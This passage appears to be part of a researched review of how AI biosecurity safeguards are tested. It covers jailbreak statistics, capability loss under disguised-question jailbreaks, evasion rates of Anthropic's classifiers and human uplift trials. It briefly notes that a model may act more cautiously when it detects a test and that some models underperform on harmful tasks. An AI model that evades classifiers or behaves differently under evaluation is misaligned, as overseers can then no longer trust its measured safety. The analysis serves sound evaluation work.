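To cover skilled attacks as well as fixed prompts, Kaur replaces the two harm rates with the attack procedure's chances of producing harmful output, *q*<sub>1</sub> from an unsafe model and *q*<sub>0</sub> from an acceptable one. The ratio for *n* failed attacks is then [(1 − *q*<sub>1</sub>)/(1 − *q*<sub>0</sub>)]<sup>*n*</sup>.

Suppose an attack has a 90% chance of succeeding whether a model's safeguards are good or bad. Neither a success nor a failure is then evidence about which kind of safeguards the model has. Repeating the attack does not help, because the likelihood ratio is still exactly 1. A test can therefore produce a high success rate even if it cannot distinguish good safeguards from bad ones.

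This is a good argument for reporting time, as the UK AI Security Institute does, since it has bypassed every system it has tested.

A test that almost never succeeds has the same defect. None of FAR.AI's 1,500 variants was a universal biology jailbreak for Grok 4.5, Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol. That result would mean little if the variants could not beat a weak biology safeguard either. Kaur would require testers to check this with a positive control, a model known to have the dangerous ability, on which they can measure how often their procedure works. FAR.AI's results contain a rough substitute. Ten of the red-teamer's variants worked on Grok 4.3, so that part of the test can detect at least some weak biology safeguards.

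Kaur's reporting template puts these requirements together. Testers would complete it for each model and each category of harm before using a clean result to argue that a model is safe. Its main fields are:

- the category of harm, the threat it represents and the attack procedure;
- what counts as one trial, the number of trials, the number of harmful results and the number of responses per prompt;
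- the correlation between related prompts, and the effective sample size after correcting for it;
- a 95% upper bound on the harm rate, the smallest difference the test aimed to detect, and its chance of detecting that difference;
- the strength of evidence required, with the costs and starting odds behind it;
- the procedure's success rates against unsafe and acceptable models, and the resulting likelihood ratio;
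- results for reworded requests and unfamiliar attacks, and how closely the test prompts resemble real use;
- the strongest claim that the evidence supports.

Some of this would take developers almost no effort. In its report on Claude 2, Anthropic said that four of 328 prompts had produced a response more harmful than a standard refusal. It had sampled five responses to each prompt but did not report how many of the 1,640 were harmful. Readers could calculate the failure rate per prompt but not the rate per response, which is closer to what users experience. In a preliminary review of nine developers' reports, Kaur found only one result with both an exact count of harmful outcomes and an exact total.

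Other fields in the template are much harder to complete. To measure *q*<sub>0</sub>, testers need a model that everyone accepts as safe enough, and developers have not agreed on what that means for biology. Kaur would let testers use an upper bound instead, which gives a cautious estimate of how much a clean result proves. The template also has no field for the model's capability during a bypass, so it would supplement the paired figures GovAI recommends rather than replace them.

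### From a safeguard's score to a safer system

Even a sound measurement of one safeguard can mislead if the product has several. Suppose a classifier and the model's own refusals each stop 60 of 100 attacks when tested alone. If both stop the same 60, the other 40 get through and the classifier adds nothing. If their failures are unrelated, about 16 get through. If each stops everything the other misses, none get through. The two scores are the same in all three cases. A higher classifier score makes the product safer only if the additional attacks it blocks would have succeeded against the rest of the system.

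Testing only one layer of safeguards can also make a product look less safe than it is. Xin, Chen and colleagues point out in *Jailbreaking Attacks vs. Content Safety Filters* that earlier jailbreak studies tested models without the content filters that usually accompany them. Some attacks that worked on the model alone would presumably have failed against the full product.

The requests in a test may also differ from those that users send. Kaur compared two common sets of harmful prompts with 9,089 real queries to chatbots. The test prompts resembled one another more than three times as closely as they resembled the real queries. This is weak evidence about biological misuse, because the real queries came from ordinary use, and a good attack test should look different. A comparison with real attacks would be more relevant, but Kaur knows of no large public collection of them. Without a reason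 to think that test requests resemble real attacks, finding no failures in a test puts no limit on how often safeguards fail against real attacks.

Attackers can also switch to another model after a refusal, so a stronger safeguard protects the public mainly when the model it guards can do something dangerous that other models cannot.

### What skilled attacks and rankings can still show

Kaur's arithmetic is also a good reply to the sceptics, because a skilled attack that adapts to the model can provide as much evidence as thousands of fixed prompts. Suppose an attack campaign breaks 90% of unsafe models and 10% of acceptable ones. If it fails, the likelihood ratio for the model being unsafe is 0.1/0.9, or 0.11. If unsafe models respond harmfully to 0.1% of fixed prompts and acceptable ones to 0.05%, it would take about 4,400 prompts without a harmful response to match that. Two failed campaigns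 would cut the odds that the model is unsafe to about an eightieth of their starting value.

Kaur chose the 90% and 10% for illustration, and nobody has shown that a real biology campaign separates models so well. The campaigns must also be independent. An expert who sends 100 prompts, adjusting each to the last reply, has completed one trial, not 100. The 198,000 queries in Anthropic's test of its production classifiers therefore represent far fewer independent trials. Repeating a campaign properly would require different testers who don't know what the previous ones learned. Even then, a model that detects the test and responds more cautiously will look safer than it is.

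Defenders of red-teaming can also say that even a small test is informative if it finds a bypass. Chouldechova and colleagues agree, and exempt red-teaming from their criticism when it aims only to prove that a failure is possible. But if the question is how often a model fails, a single failure can count in the model's favour. In 520 prompts, a model with a 1% harm rate would produce about five harmful answers on average, and one with a 0.5% rate would produce between two and three. A single harmful answer fits the safer model better, and cuts the odds that the model is the one with the 1% rate to about a seventh of what they were before the test.

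But one reproducible success is nearly enough to show that someone can get dangerous help from the model. If the chance of a false alarm is 5%, a success can multiply the odds that the model is vulnerable by as much as 20, while a test that finds nothing barely changes them. For universal jailbreaks, whether anyone can succeed is usually the more relevant question, because an attacker needs only one jailbreak. The Institute's successes are therefore still strong evidence that the systems it tested were vulnerable.

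Test designers can also correct many of the faults that Chouldechova and colleagues describe. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026) checked its automated grader against human judgements, set explicit scoring criteria and kept records so that others could repeat its experiments. It still warns that the bypass rate is sensitive to how testers configure the attack.

Supporters of shared tests can accept that the absolute figures are unreliable and still defend the rankings. An experiment in *A Layered Input-Output Defense for Open-Weight Language Models under Adaptive Jailbreak Attack* (2026) partly supports them. On a sample of 100 harmful requests, fixed attacks succeeded on 33 against an undefended model and 11 against one with layered defences. When the attacker could adapt, the numbers rose to 72 and 48. The fixed test ranked the two models correctly but exaggerated the relative benefit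 of the defences, because the undefended model failed three times as often under fixed attacks but only one and a half times as often under adaptive ones.

Rankings are less reliable when models score close together. *Safety Benchmarks as Measurement Instruments* (2026), which compared five safety tests, found that the order of mid-ranked models was unstable and that scoring choices affected the results more than the choice of prompts. FAR.AI's overall gap between 63 universal jailbreaks and none is large enough to remain clear despite considerable error. Gray Swan's biology rates are much closer, at 3.3% for GPT-6.2 Sol and 2.9% for GPT-6.2 Astra. Under the assumptions Kaur uses for comparing two models, a tester would need about 23,000 independent attempts on each to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference that small. About 500 on each would give the same chance of distinguishing Astra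 from Gemini 4 Neon, at 6.2%. If the grader makes different mistakes on Sol and Astra, the ranking could be wrong even after 23,000 attempts on each.

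## Does a bypassed model keep its abilities?

A high bypass rate matters less if the bypass ruins the model's answers, so supporters of paired figures want developers to also measure how much capability the model loses. These measurements have changed a lot as models have improved.

### Jailbreaks that produced nothing useful

Researchers took up this question because some published attacks worked much less well than reported. Souly, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks*, tried to reproduce an attack whose inventors had claimed a 43% success rate against GPT-4. They read the full responses and found that most were vacuous or incoherent. Many earlier studies had counted any reply as a success unless it was an explicit refusal.

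Their own test, StrongREJECT, has 313 prompts in six categories of harm, none of them specific to biology. They chose questions that anyone with internet access could answer well within an hour, so that publishing a model's responses would not spread dangerous information. An automated grader decides whether the model refused, then rates how specific and how convincing the answer is, each from 0 to 1:

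$$\text{score} = (1 - \text{refused}) \times \frac{\text{specific} + \text{convincing}}{2}$$

The term "refused" is 1 for a refusal and 0 otherwise. A fluent answer with no usable detail might get 0.5 for being convincing and 0 for being specific, for a total score of 0.25. A grader that looked only for refusals would count it as a complete success. Souly and colleagues also paid people to rate 1,361 responses. On average, a program that searched for refusal phrases scored the responses 0.48 higher than the people did, while the StrongREJECT grader scored them 0.01 higher.

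Most of the 37 jailbreaks tested did far worse individually than their inventors had reported. But an attacker who tried all 37 on each prompt and kept the best answer would have scored at least 0.95 on all three models.

A low score can mean that the model withheld information or that the jailbreak made its answers worse. To separate the two, Souly and colleagues tested the jailbreaks on a model without safety training, which would have answered anyway, and on GPT-4o with 171 harmless exam questions. In both experiments, the jailbreaks that were best at overcoming refusals tended to worsen the answers most.

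### Teaching a model to refuse arithmetic

StrongREJECT rates whether an answer is convincing, but a convincing answer can be wrong. Checking correctness on real weapons questions would take specialists, and the resulting answer key would be dangerous. In *The Jailbreak Tax*, Nikolić, Sun and colleagues (2025) avoided both problems by making models refuse questions with known answers.

The researchers instructed or trained versions of Llama 3.1, Meta's open-weight model, to refuse questions on mathematics or biology. The biology questions came from a public multiple-choice test of biosecurity knowledge. For Claude 3.5 Haiku, they relied on the model's existing safeguards and reworded school mathematics problems to mention subjects such as bombs, without changing the calculations. They then bypassed the refusals and graded the answers. The mathematics answers would teach an attacker nothing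 dangerous, but the researchers could still use them to measure how much the bypass reduced accuracy. They compared Llama's scores with its scores before they made it refuse, and Claude's with its scores on problems reworded to mention harmless things such as unicorns.

Their measure, the jailbreak tax, is the capability loss on only the questions that the model answered under the bypass. The worst of the eight attacks cut accuracy in mathematics by 92%, but others left it almost unchanged, so the refusal training could not have caused the losses. Unlike Souly and colleagues, Nikolić and colleagues did not find a clear link between how often an attack succeeded and how much it reduced accuracy. On Claude 3.5 Haiku, some attacks got answers to more than 99% of the questions, and losses reached 26%.

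They also compared three sizes of Llama 3.1 and found that the larger models did not lose less of their ability when jailbroken. If that held for later models, developers could expect many jailbreaks to keep making the answers worse, however capable the models became.

### Twenty-eight jailbreaks on Claude

In May 2026, Zhu and colleagues at Anthropic reported the opposite. They tested 28 jailbreaks on five Claude models, from the small Haiku 4.5 to Opus 4.6. They ran Opus 4.6 both normally and at "maximum thinking effort", which lets the model reason at length before answering. Most of the jailbreaks came from Anthropic's bounty participants and from government red teams, so they were closer to what real safeguards face than the academic attacks in earlier studies. Nineteen of the 28 disguise the question, so the model has to decipher it before answering.

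The researchers used five multiple-choice tests of biology and general science. They asked each question in ten different ways and kept the best-scoring way for each jailbreak and test, as a careful attacker would. They measured the normal score by the same method without a jailbreak, then calculated the capability loss, or relative loss, from the two scores.

On GPQA Diamond, a graduate-level science test, Haiku 4.5 normally scores 64.6% but averaged 39.1% across the jailbreaks, a relative loss of 39.5%. Opus 4.6 at maximum effort fell from 92.4% to 87.3%, a relative loss of 5.5%.

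The table averages the results over all five tests.

| Model | Normal score | Score under a jailbreak | Average relative loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Haiku 4.5 | 61.2% | 40.8% | 33.1% |
| Sonnet 4 | 67.9% | 51.9% | 24.3% |
| Sonnet 4.5 | 70.2% | 57.3% | 18.6% |
| Opus 4.5 | 77.6% | 68.4% | 11.8% |
| Opus 4.6 | 77.8% | 68.8% | 11.4% |
| Opus 4.6, maximum effort | 83.6% | 76.5% | 7.7% |

Between the top and bottom rows, the normal score rises by 22 points and the jailbroken score by 36, so attackers gained more from the better model than honest users did. At maximum effort, a jailbroken Opus 4.6 scored higher than an ordinary Sonnet 4.5 on every test.

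This is most likely because stronger models are better at working out the original question from its disguised form. Zhu and colleagues read transcripts from three of the models and found that success at recovering the question correlated strongly with accuracy (r = 0.79), and that Opus 4.5 could read several disguises that Haiku 4.5 could not. Jailbreaks that leave the question readable reduce accuracy only slightly on every model more capable than Haiku.

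Anthropic's *Next Generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that some jailbreaks cut a model's GPQA Diamond score from 74% to as little as 32%, a relative loss of 57%. Sonnet 4.5, which also scores 74% without a jailbreak, averaged 57% across the 28 jailbreaks, a relative loss of only 24%. But attackers don't pick jailbreaks at random, and one who could choose freely would keep more of the model's ability than in either case. Anthropic warned that attackers could probably find methods that preserve more of it.

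### Recall and reasoning

The losses varied widely across the five tests. Zhu and colleagues estimated how much reasoning each test needs by comparing a model's score when it answered immediately with its best score when it could reason first.

| Test | Subject | Points gained by reasoning | Average loss, all models | Loss, Opus 4.6 at maximum effort |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WMDP Bio | Biosecurity knowledge | 1 | 12% | 2% |
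| ProtocolQA | Laboratory protocols | 7 | 12% | 0% |
| VCT, text questions only | Virology troubleshooting | 7 | 19% | 6% |
| CloningScenarios | Planning DNA cloning | 17 | 25% | 25% |
| GPQA Diamond | Graduate-level science | 25 | 22% | 6% |

Scores fell most, on average, on the two tests where reasoning helps most. Zhu and colleagues suggest that decoding a complicated jailbreak uses up capacity the model needs for the problem, and that small errors then compound over several steps. They did not test that explanation, and they call the pattern suggestive because it rests on only five tests. Nikolić and colleagues had found no such pattern in mathematics, where their most damaging attack lowered scores more on primary-school problems than on the hardest competition problems.

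One test, CloningScenarios, also accounts for most of Opus 4.6's remaining loss. Without it, the model's average loss at maximum effort would be 3.5% instead of 7.7%. The test probably has only 33 questions, because every normal score on it is a multiple of one thirty-third. The model's 25% loss on it therefore amounts to about eight questions.

CloningScenarios also shows how relative loss can mislead. Turning the thinking effort up to maximum raised Opus 4.6's jailbroken score on it from 62.7% to 73.2%. The relative loss still grew, from 17% to 25%, because the normal score rose even more, from 75.8% to 97.0%. A developer who reported only the loss would make an improvement for attackers look like a setback.

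Another problem with multiple-choice tests is that guessing earns marks. WMDP offers four options, so a model that knew nothing would still score about 25%. Haiku 4.5's drop from 82.2% to 55.1% is a loss of 33% by the study's formula, but 47% if only the score above 25% is counted. The same correction raises the loss for Opus 4.6 at maximum effort only from 2.3% to 3.2%. In five of the ten ways of asking, the answer options were in plain text, so a model could sometimes choose sensibly without understanding the question. Both effects make the weaker models look better than they are, so the real gap between weak and strong models is probably wider than the study reports.

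### Evasion and loss on one plot

Anthropic's current classifiers block most of the 28 jailbreaks, and a blocked jailbreak is no use to an attacker even if it preserves the model's ability. Zhu and colleagues therefore used 25 harmful biology prompts to measure each jailbreak's evasion rate, the share of exchanges that the newest deployed classifier failed to block. They did this for the three models that Anthropic protects with these classifiers, and plotted each evasion rate against the capability loss that jailbreak caused.

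| Jailbreak | Evasion rate | Capability loss |
|---|---|---|
| The strongest, an automated attack | 92–100% | Under 5% |
| The closest competitor | 84% on two of the three models | 10–14% |
| Some complex jailbreaks | 52–92% | About a third |
| Most of the others | Near zero | From slight to severe |

Opus 4.6 at maximum effort lost only 2% of its ability under the automated attack in the table's first row. The other attacks reduced the model's ability by a tenth to a third, which would be fairly reassuring if attackers had no better way past the classifier.

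In tests by Zhu and colleagues, versions of the attack that evaded the classifier more thoroughly did not reduce the model's ability more (r = −0.07), so a stricter classifier may not force attackers into more damaging versions. The tests covered 135 versions from a single automated run, using Sonnet 4.5 and GPQA Diamond. Only six versions were in the most evasive group, so the tests could have missed a small effect, but they showed no sign of a large one.

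Twenty-five prompts is a small sample for estimating evasion rates. An attack with a true rate of 88.7% would still succeed on all 25 prompts about 5% of the time (0.887<sup>25</sup> ≈ 0.05), so a perfect result is compatible with a true rate near 89%. The strongest attack's lowest result, 23 successes out of 25, is compatible with a true rate of about 77%. Both calculations assume the prompts are independent. This uncertainty matters for ranking attacks with similar scores, but it matters much less to the developer, because a classifier that misses 77% of dangerous exchanges has also failed.

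A bigger doubt is whether the exchanges that got through contained anything useful. The evasion rate counts every exchange the classifier did not block, so it would apparently include any reply in which the model refused or misunderstood the question. The losses were measured on different questions, the harmless ones in the five tests. The plot shows that one attack can pass the classifier and leave the model able to answer science questions, but it does not directly show the model answering the 25 harmful prompts accurately.

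Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that they assume the losses carry over from harmless questions to harmful ones. The losses could be larger on harmful questions, in which case their results would overstate how helpful the model is. A jailbroken model may pick the right option on an exam but give a vague or incomplete answer to a dangerous request, which StrongREJECT was designed to detect. Anthropic's bounties do score the detail of answers to harmful questions, but by comparing them with another model's answers rather than with correct ones.

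### A larger loss on longer tasks

Someone using a model for a months-long project would want more than exam answers. In a preliminary experiment, Zhu and colleagues gave a version of Opus 4.6 with its safeguards off thirty open-ended biology tasks that required it to search the web, delegate work to other copies of itself and write up a final answer. It scored 58.6% without a jailbreak. Across nine jailbreaks, it lost an average of 40% of that score, compared with 8–15% for the same model on the exam questions.

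This is the best evidence that capability loss still protects anyone. It fits the idea that errors compound over many steps, and a biological weapons project has many steps. But the losses ranged from 1.7% to 75.6%, and an attacker would look for a jailbreak at the low end. The strongest attack on the exam questions also reduced performance much more here, which the researchers attribute to the way they inserted it into the task. They expect a real attacker would adapt it.

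The experiment is also hard to interpret because the agents did not stay disguised throughout. Under the five jailbreaks meant to hide the work from start to finish, the agents on average left between a quarter and three quarters of their turns in plain text, which a monitor could have read. Disguising everything might have reduced their ability further, though a more skilful adaptation might have reduced it less. The 40% figure comes from a first attempt at attacking an agent, so it would be risky to treat it as a lasting property of agents.

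### Do other models follow the same pattern?

Anthropic's researchers studied only Anthropic's models. This raises little concern about self-interest, because the result weakens an argument the company had used in its own favour. But Claude models may share training methods that make them unusually good at reading disguised questions. Zhu and colleagues expect the trend to hold for other model families, though no team appears to have repeated the study on one.

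In the closest earlier study, by contrast, Nikolić and colleagues found no benefit from size in Llama 3.1. But the two studies treat refusals differently. Suppose a model normally gets 80 of 100 questions right, but under a jailbreak it refuses 50 and gets 40 of the other 50 right. Nikolić and colleagues leave out the refusals, so its accuracy is still 80% and the tax is zero. Zhu and colleagues divide by all 100 questions, so its accuracy is 40% and the loss is 50%. Some of the losses in the Claude study could therefore come from refusals.

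The models also barely overlap in ability. Without a jailbreak, the largest Llama 3.1 scored 82.8% on the WMDP biology questions, and Haiku 4.5, the weakest Claude model in the 2026 study, scored 82.2%. Both findings could be correct if the loss of ability starts to shrink only above roughly that level. *A Toolkit for Estimating the Safety-Gap* found that larger Llama 3 models kept or improved their knowledge of hazardous chemistry when researchers removed the safeguards, but that experiment involved no jailbreaks, so it cannot settle whether this explanation is right. A test of recent models from OpenAI, Google or a Chinese developer, with the same jailbreaks and both ways of counting, would be much more informative.

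### Counting on the loss in a safety case

Developers have used capability loss as a reason to think their models are safe. In its safeguards report of May 2025, Anthropic expected any highly effective public jailbreak to come with at least some loss of ability. In its risk report of February 2026, it wrote that most of the universal jailbreaks found by its red-teaming appeared to degrade the model significantly, "based on limited testing". Anthropic relied mainly on universal jailbreaks being rare and on its ability to fix them, and it counted the capability loss as a further reduction in risk.

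Three months later, Zhu and colleagues advised developers not to rely on capability loss in safety cases at all, and not to discount a jailbroken model's uplift without testing the particular combination of model, jailbreak and task. This advice is justified because the error could be large. A developer might assume that a jailbreak removes a third of the model's ability, as it did on average for Haiku 4.5, and lower the risk estimate by a third. If attackers have a method that removes only 2%, and risk rises in proportion to ability, the true risk is almost one and a half times the estimate.

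A developer that has measured a 40% loss on agent tasks could reasonably count that loss for the jailbreaks it tested. But the loss depends on the attack as well as the model, and attackers can keep looking for a jailbreak that reduces ability less. The developer also can't assume the figure applies to its next model, which may interpret the same disguised requests more easily. Even if the loss persists, a strong model may still be more useful than a weaker one with no safeguards. Only human trials can measure whether the remaining ability would help a real person.

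Capability loss is more useful for deciding what to repair first. In its February report, Anthropic says that how it responds to a jailbreak, and how quickly, depends on factors including how well the jailbreak preserves the model's abilities and how widely it is known. A jailbreak that reduces the model's capability by 2% needs a faster repair than one that reduces it by 60%, provided the developer measures the loss on its current model and on the kind of task an attacker would want done.

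## Does a bypassed model's ability help a real person?

A jailbroken model's score on a biology benchmark measures how well it answers questions someone else wrote. A person trying to build a weapon would have to think of the questions, recognise wrong answers and carry out the correct instructions in a laboratory. The score does not measure whether they could do this with the model's help, so measuring uplift requires an experiment with human participants.

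### How an uplift trial works

Researchers recruit people who resemble the attackers they worry about and randomly assign some of them to use a model. Without random assignment, the people who chose to use the model might also be more skilled or determined. The control group uses only the internet because, as Anthropic argues, a model should be compared with the alternative that people can reach most easily. Asking volunteers to make a weapon would be unethical, so both groups attempt a safe proxy task that needs similar skills.

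Researchers can report the result as a difference or a ratio, and the choice affects how large it looks. If a model raises the success rate from 1% to 3%, the ratio is 3 and 20 more people in every 1,000 succeed, whereas if it raises the rate from 30% to 50%, the ratio is about 1.7 but 200 more succeed. Readers can work out both measures if the researchers publish each group's success rate.

Vaccaro and colleagues want developers to run such trials routinely, because red-teaming stops once harmful text appears. Their framework for measuring "harmful capability uplift" adds a test of the model working alone to these two groups. If people with the model do better than the model alone, they are contributing something themselves.

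The framework also treats overlooking a dangerous model as worse than a false alarm, which reverses a usual priority in statistics. Vaccaro and colleagues therefore want trials large enough to have a 95% chance of detecting the smallest uplift that would be a safety concern. If a trial finds no significant difference, researchers should check whether the whole plausible range of uplift lies below a limit they set beforehand, rather than report that the trial found no uplift.

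Vaccaro and colleagues give a fivefold uplift as an example of such a limit, but one ratio cannot suit every task. If 30% of people succeed with the internet alone, a model that made everyone succeed would provide only a 3.3-fold uplift.

Few trials have come close to this standard. Vaccaro and colleagues list nine from before 2026, four of them without a published uplift figure. In the other five, uplift ratios range from 0.94, in a trial with 15 teams, to 2.5 for Claude Opus 4. Most of these ratios compare marks for written work, so a ratio of 2 does not mean someone is twice as likely to make a weapon. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* (2025) assessed seven developers and credited only Anthropic with a trial, which had groups of eight to ten people, but Vaccaro and colleagues also list earlier trials by OpenAI and Meta.

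### Eight weeks in a laboratory

The best evidence on hands-on work comes from a trial that the research organisation Active Site ran in the summer of 2025. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes the trial, which had 153 participants with little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. The researchers randomly assigned 77 of them to use the internet and the leading models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, with the safety classifiers switched off. The other 76 had only the internet.

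Over 39 four-hour sessions, the participants attempted five tasks that stood in for the steps of making a virus from its genetic sequence. None of the tasks involved a dangerous virus. Participants received goals but no instructions, so they had to find their own methods and choose their own materials. The assessors did not know which group had produced the results.

Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). The ratio of the two rates is 0.79, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.24 to 2.62. If the true success rate without AI is 6.6%, the true rate with AI could plausibly be anywhere from under 2% to about 17%.

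The range is so wide because hardly anyone succeeded. The researchers chose the size of the trial assuming success rates of 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it. At the rate they observed, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, which would raise the success rate from 6.6% to about 12%, and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling, which would raise it to about 17%.

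The AI group seemed to make more partial progress. In cell culture, 68.8% succeeded with AI and 55.3% without it, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance. The AI group was also ahead at 21 of the 22 steps that the researchers tracked, measured by the share of participants who reached each step. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* describes the results as a positive trend. The count of steps overstates that trend, because someone in the AI group who gets past an early obstacle can add to the group's lead at every later step.

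After the trial, Hong and colleagues pooled the tasks in a statistical model and estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.42 times as likely, with a 95% range of 0.74 to 2.62. Even the top of that range is well below a fivefold uplift, which is fairly reassuring about these models and tasks. A co-author of the trial wrote for the AI testing organisation METR (2026) that the result surprised most experts and led several people to lower their estimates of the risk.

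### Larger effects on paper

Trials without laboratory work have found much more uplift. In the UK AI Security Institute's protocol-writing trial, the odds ratio was 4.7 (95% range 2.8 to 7.9), so the benefit is clear. The uplift ratio is much less certain. It would be about 4 if 5% of the internet group had written a feasible protocol, but only 1.6 if 50% had. The Institute does not say whether the models' safeguards were on.

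The Institute also reports that novices with a model can succeed at hard laboratory tasks, and that those who used the model more were more likely to succeed. The Institute gives no success rate for a control group in those studies. The link between use and success may arise because determined people both ask more questions and work harder. In Active Site's trial, heavier users of AI were not significantly more likely to succeed at cell culture, the only task with enough successes to check.

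In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave 57 novices biology problems to solve on a computer, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Participants with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet (95% range 2.63 to 6.87). The AI group also beat experts on three of the four problem sets that had expert scores.

These participants used ordinary models with their safeguards on, and 89.6% reported little difficulty getting information relevant to misuse, so an attacker would not have needed a bypass for much of this work. But only ten people did the written and multiple-choice tests, and they switched between AI and the internet on a fixed schedule rather than at random. Some participants had also tested language models before, which could have made them better at using AI than most novices.

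The models working alone often scored higher than novices using them. A person who doesn't know what to ask or which answer to trust can't make full use of a model's ability, which is one reason a benchmark score can overestimate uplift.

### Practical skill or bad advice?

One explanation for the difference between the laboratory and written results is that novices lack practical skill, which biologists call tacit knowledge. People gain it by doing the work or watching someone else do it. If lack of this knowledge is the main obstacle, better text from a better model will not help much.

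Several of Active Site's findings fit this explanation. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, probably because videos show technique better than text does. Between the second and eighth weeks, the AI group came to see the models as less helpful, while the internet group increasingly believed that AI would have helped them.

The competing explanation is that the models gave bad advice. In November 2026, researchers from SecureBio and the policy institute RAND tested this explanation by reviewing the participants' conversations and laboratory notebooks. In *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans focus on choosing materials and a method, a part of the DNA assembly task that people could do entirely on a computer. A model should be able to help with this regardless of the user's manual skill.

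Of the 60 people in the AI group who had requested materials, only 29 had a plan that could have worked. Their notebooks showed that 27 used a wrong combination of materials in their last attempt, and another four used the wrong method. In the original analysis, 56 appeared to have chosen correctly, but many of them had requested several materials, of which only some were right. Because only 12 people completed the task, most of the others had seemed to fail at the laboratory work.

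| People in the AI group | Number |
|---|---|
| Requested materials | 60 |
| Had a workable plan in their last attempt | 29 |
| Completed the task | 12 |

The success rate in the hands-on part could therefore be as high as 41% (12 of 29), instead of 21% (12 of 56). About two thirds of the 48 people who requested materials and failed (31) had an unworkable plan. The other 17 had a workable plan but still failed, so practical skill probably still mattered.

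Rodriguez and colleagues point out that people with a bad plan might have failed in the laboratory anyway. Those who recognised the right plan may also have been more able. If all 60 had started with a workable plan and succeeded at the same 41% rate, about 25 would have completed the task, roughly twice as many as did. That is an optimistic estimate of how many would have succeeded with accurate advice.

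Two other results suggest that practical skill is not the whole explanation. Experts had expected cell culture to be difficult because it depends on technique that people usually learn from a mentor, yet more than half of the internet group managed it. DNA assembly, where the models often gave wrong advice, was the only one of the five tasks on which the AI group succeeded less often than the internet group.

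Rodriguez and colleagues also found that 2026 models no longer make several of the consequential mistakes, and that they handle poorly written questions, which novices are likely to ask, much better than the 2025 models did. They expect future trials could find more uplift. The findings are good evidence that the models' advice has improved, but they do not show how many more novices would succeed with it. Finding out would take a new trial, ideally with the same tasks and 2026 models.

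Both explanations are probably partly right. Better models can correct bad advice quickly, but manual skill will change more slowly. Models that interpret photographs or guide a user through each step might help with that too. In Active Site's trial, 40% of the AI group never uploaded an image.

### People who already have the skill

A trained biologist has already overcome some of the practical obstacles that stop a novice. Developers' trials in 2026 focused on trained biologists, but tested only what participants could plan.

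In April 2026, Anthropic reported a trial in which biologists with PhDs had 16 hours to write a complete protocol for recovering a virus. Graders checked each protocol for 18 critical errors, any of which would make it fail. Twelve people using Claude Mythos Preview with its safeguards removed made 4.3 critical errors on average, compared with 6.6 for ten people using the older Claude Opus 4.6. The Mythos group did significantly better than six people with only the internet, but nobody produced a complete protocol.

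In five runs without a human partner, Mythos Preview averaged 4.0 critical errors, so the biologists seem to have added little. Anthropic warns that there would still be a significant gap between writing even a perfect protocol and carrying it out, because the procedure is difficult for experts too.

Groups this small cannot reliably rank similar models. In an earlier trial, people using Claude Opus 4.5 averaged 5.6 critical errors, fewer than people using its successor, Opus 4.6. The Opus 4.5 group could spread its 16 hours over four days instead of three, and either the extra day or chance could explain the difference.

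Two months later, Anthropic tested Claude Mythos 5, again without safeguards, with five teams that each combined a biologist, an operational expert and a skilled AI user. The teams reported moderate to high uplift in planning a biological attack, but every plan had critical gaps. These were the teams' own impressions, which are weaker evidence than a comparison with an internet-only group. Anthropic made that comparison in a chemistry trial and found significant uplift, but only seven people used the model and three worked without it.

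The most worrying result comes from a harmless exercise in which six biologists, each paired with an AI specialist, used Mythos 5 to design ways of protecting a crop from disease. Two of the three pairs without a specialist in plant disease beat all three pairs that had one. The pairs took 16 hours to do work that graders estimated would have taken 40 to 95 working days without AI. Six pairs are too few to measure the size of the effect, and no pair worked without the model, but the result suggests that Mythos 5 can replace some scarce expertise.

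Trials with skilled people doing laboratory work would be more informative. METR expects them to be much harder to run, because experts are harder to recruit than novices and success is harder to define when the research is new.

### Safeguards off is different from bypassed

None of the main trials reports using a jailbreak.

| Trial | Participants and task | Safeguards | Result with the model |
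|---|---|---|---|
| Active Site, 2025 | 153 novices, laboratory work | Classifiers off | 5.2% completed the core tasks, against 6.6% with the internet |
| UK AI Security Institute | Non-experts, writing a protocol | Not stated | 4.7 times the odds of a feasible protocol, compared with the internet |
| Zhang and colleagues | 57 novices, computer-based problems | On | 4.16 times as accurate as with the internet |
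| Anthropic, April 2026 | PhD biologists, writing a protocol | Removed | 4.3 critical errors, against 6.6 with an older model |
| Anthropic, June 2026 | Five mixed teams, planning an attack | Removed | No plan without critical gaps |

A trial that uses a model without safeguards tends to overstate how much a bypassed model would help the same person in the same time. Many jailbreaks make the model's answers worse, especially on long tasks. The user also has to spend time finding a jailbreak and keeping it working. Active Site's participants sent an average of 23 prompts a day, or about 900 over 39 sessions. Many questions in a real project would look harmless and need no jailbreak, but the rest would give the developer repeated chances to block an answer or close the account.

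Trials do not necessarily overstate the help a real attacker would get. Anthropic observed that its version of Mythos 5 without safeguards still considered refusing or underperforming on a small fraction of harmful tasks, so a good jailbreak could occasionally get more help from a model than the test version gave. A real attacker might also practise for longer than a trial participant.

Researchers also can't work out how much a jailbroken model helps by subtracting its capability loss from the result for an unguarded model. They would need a trial with the jailbroken model itself. Suppose 10% of novices succeed at a task with the internet and 30% with an unguarded model, a ratio of 3, and a jailbreak then lowers the model's exam score by a quarter. The ratio stays at 3 if the lost knowledge is irrelevant to the task, but it could fall to 1 if the model now gets an essential step wrong, or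 below 1 if people waste weeks on the bad advice.

### Old trials and new models

Active Site's upper limit of 2.62 applies only to the models, tasks and people in that trial. Four new frontier models came out while it was running, according to METR, and participants received two of them only in the last weeks. Hong and colleagues warn against using their results as a worst-case estimate. A developer who cited the trial in late 2026 as proof that a new model gives little uplift would be assuming that it still makes the same mistakes as models did in 2025.

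A trial showing that a model helped people stays useful for longer than one that found little uplift. If a model clearly helped people in 2025, a more capable one with similar safeguards will probably help at least as much. Finding little uplift from one model doesn't show that the next will also provide little.

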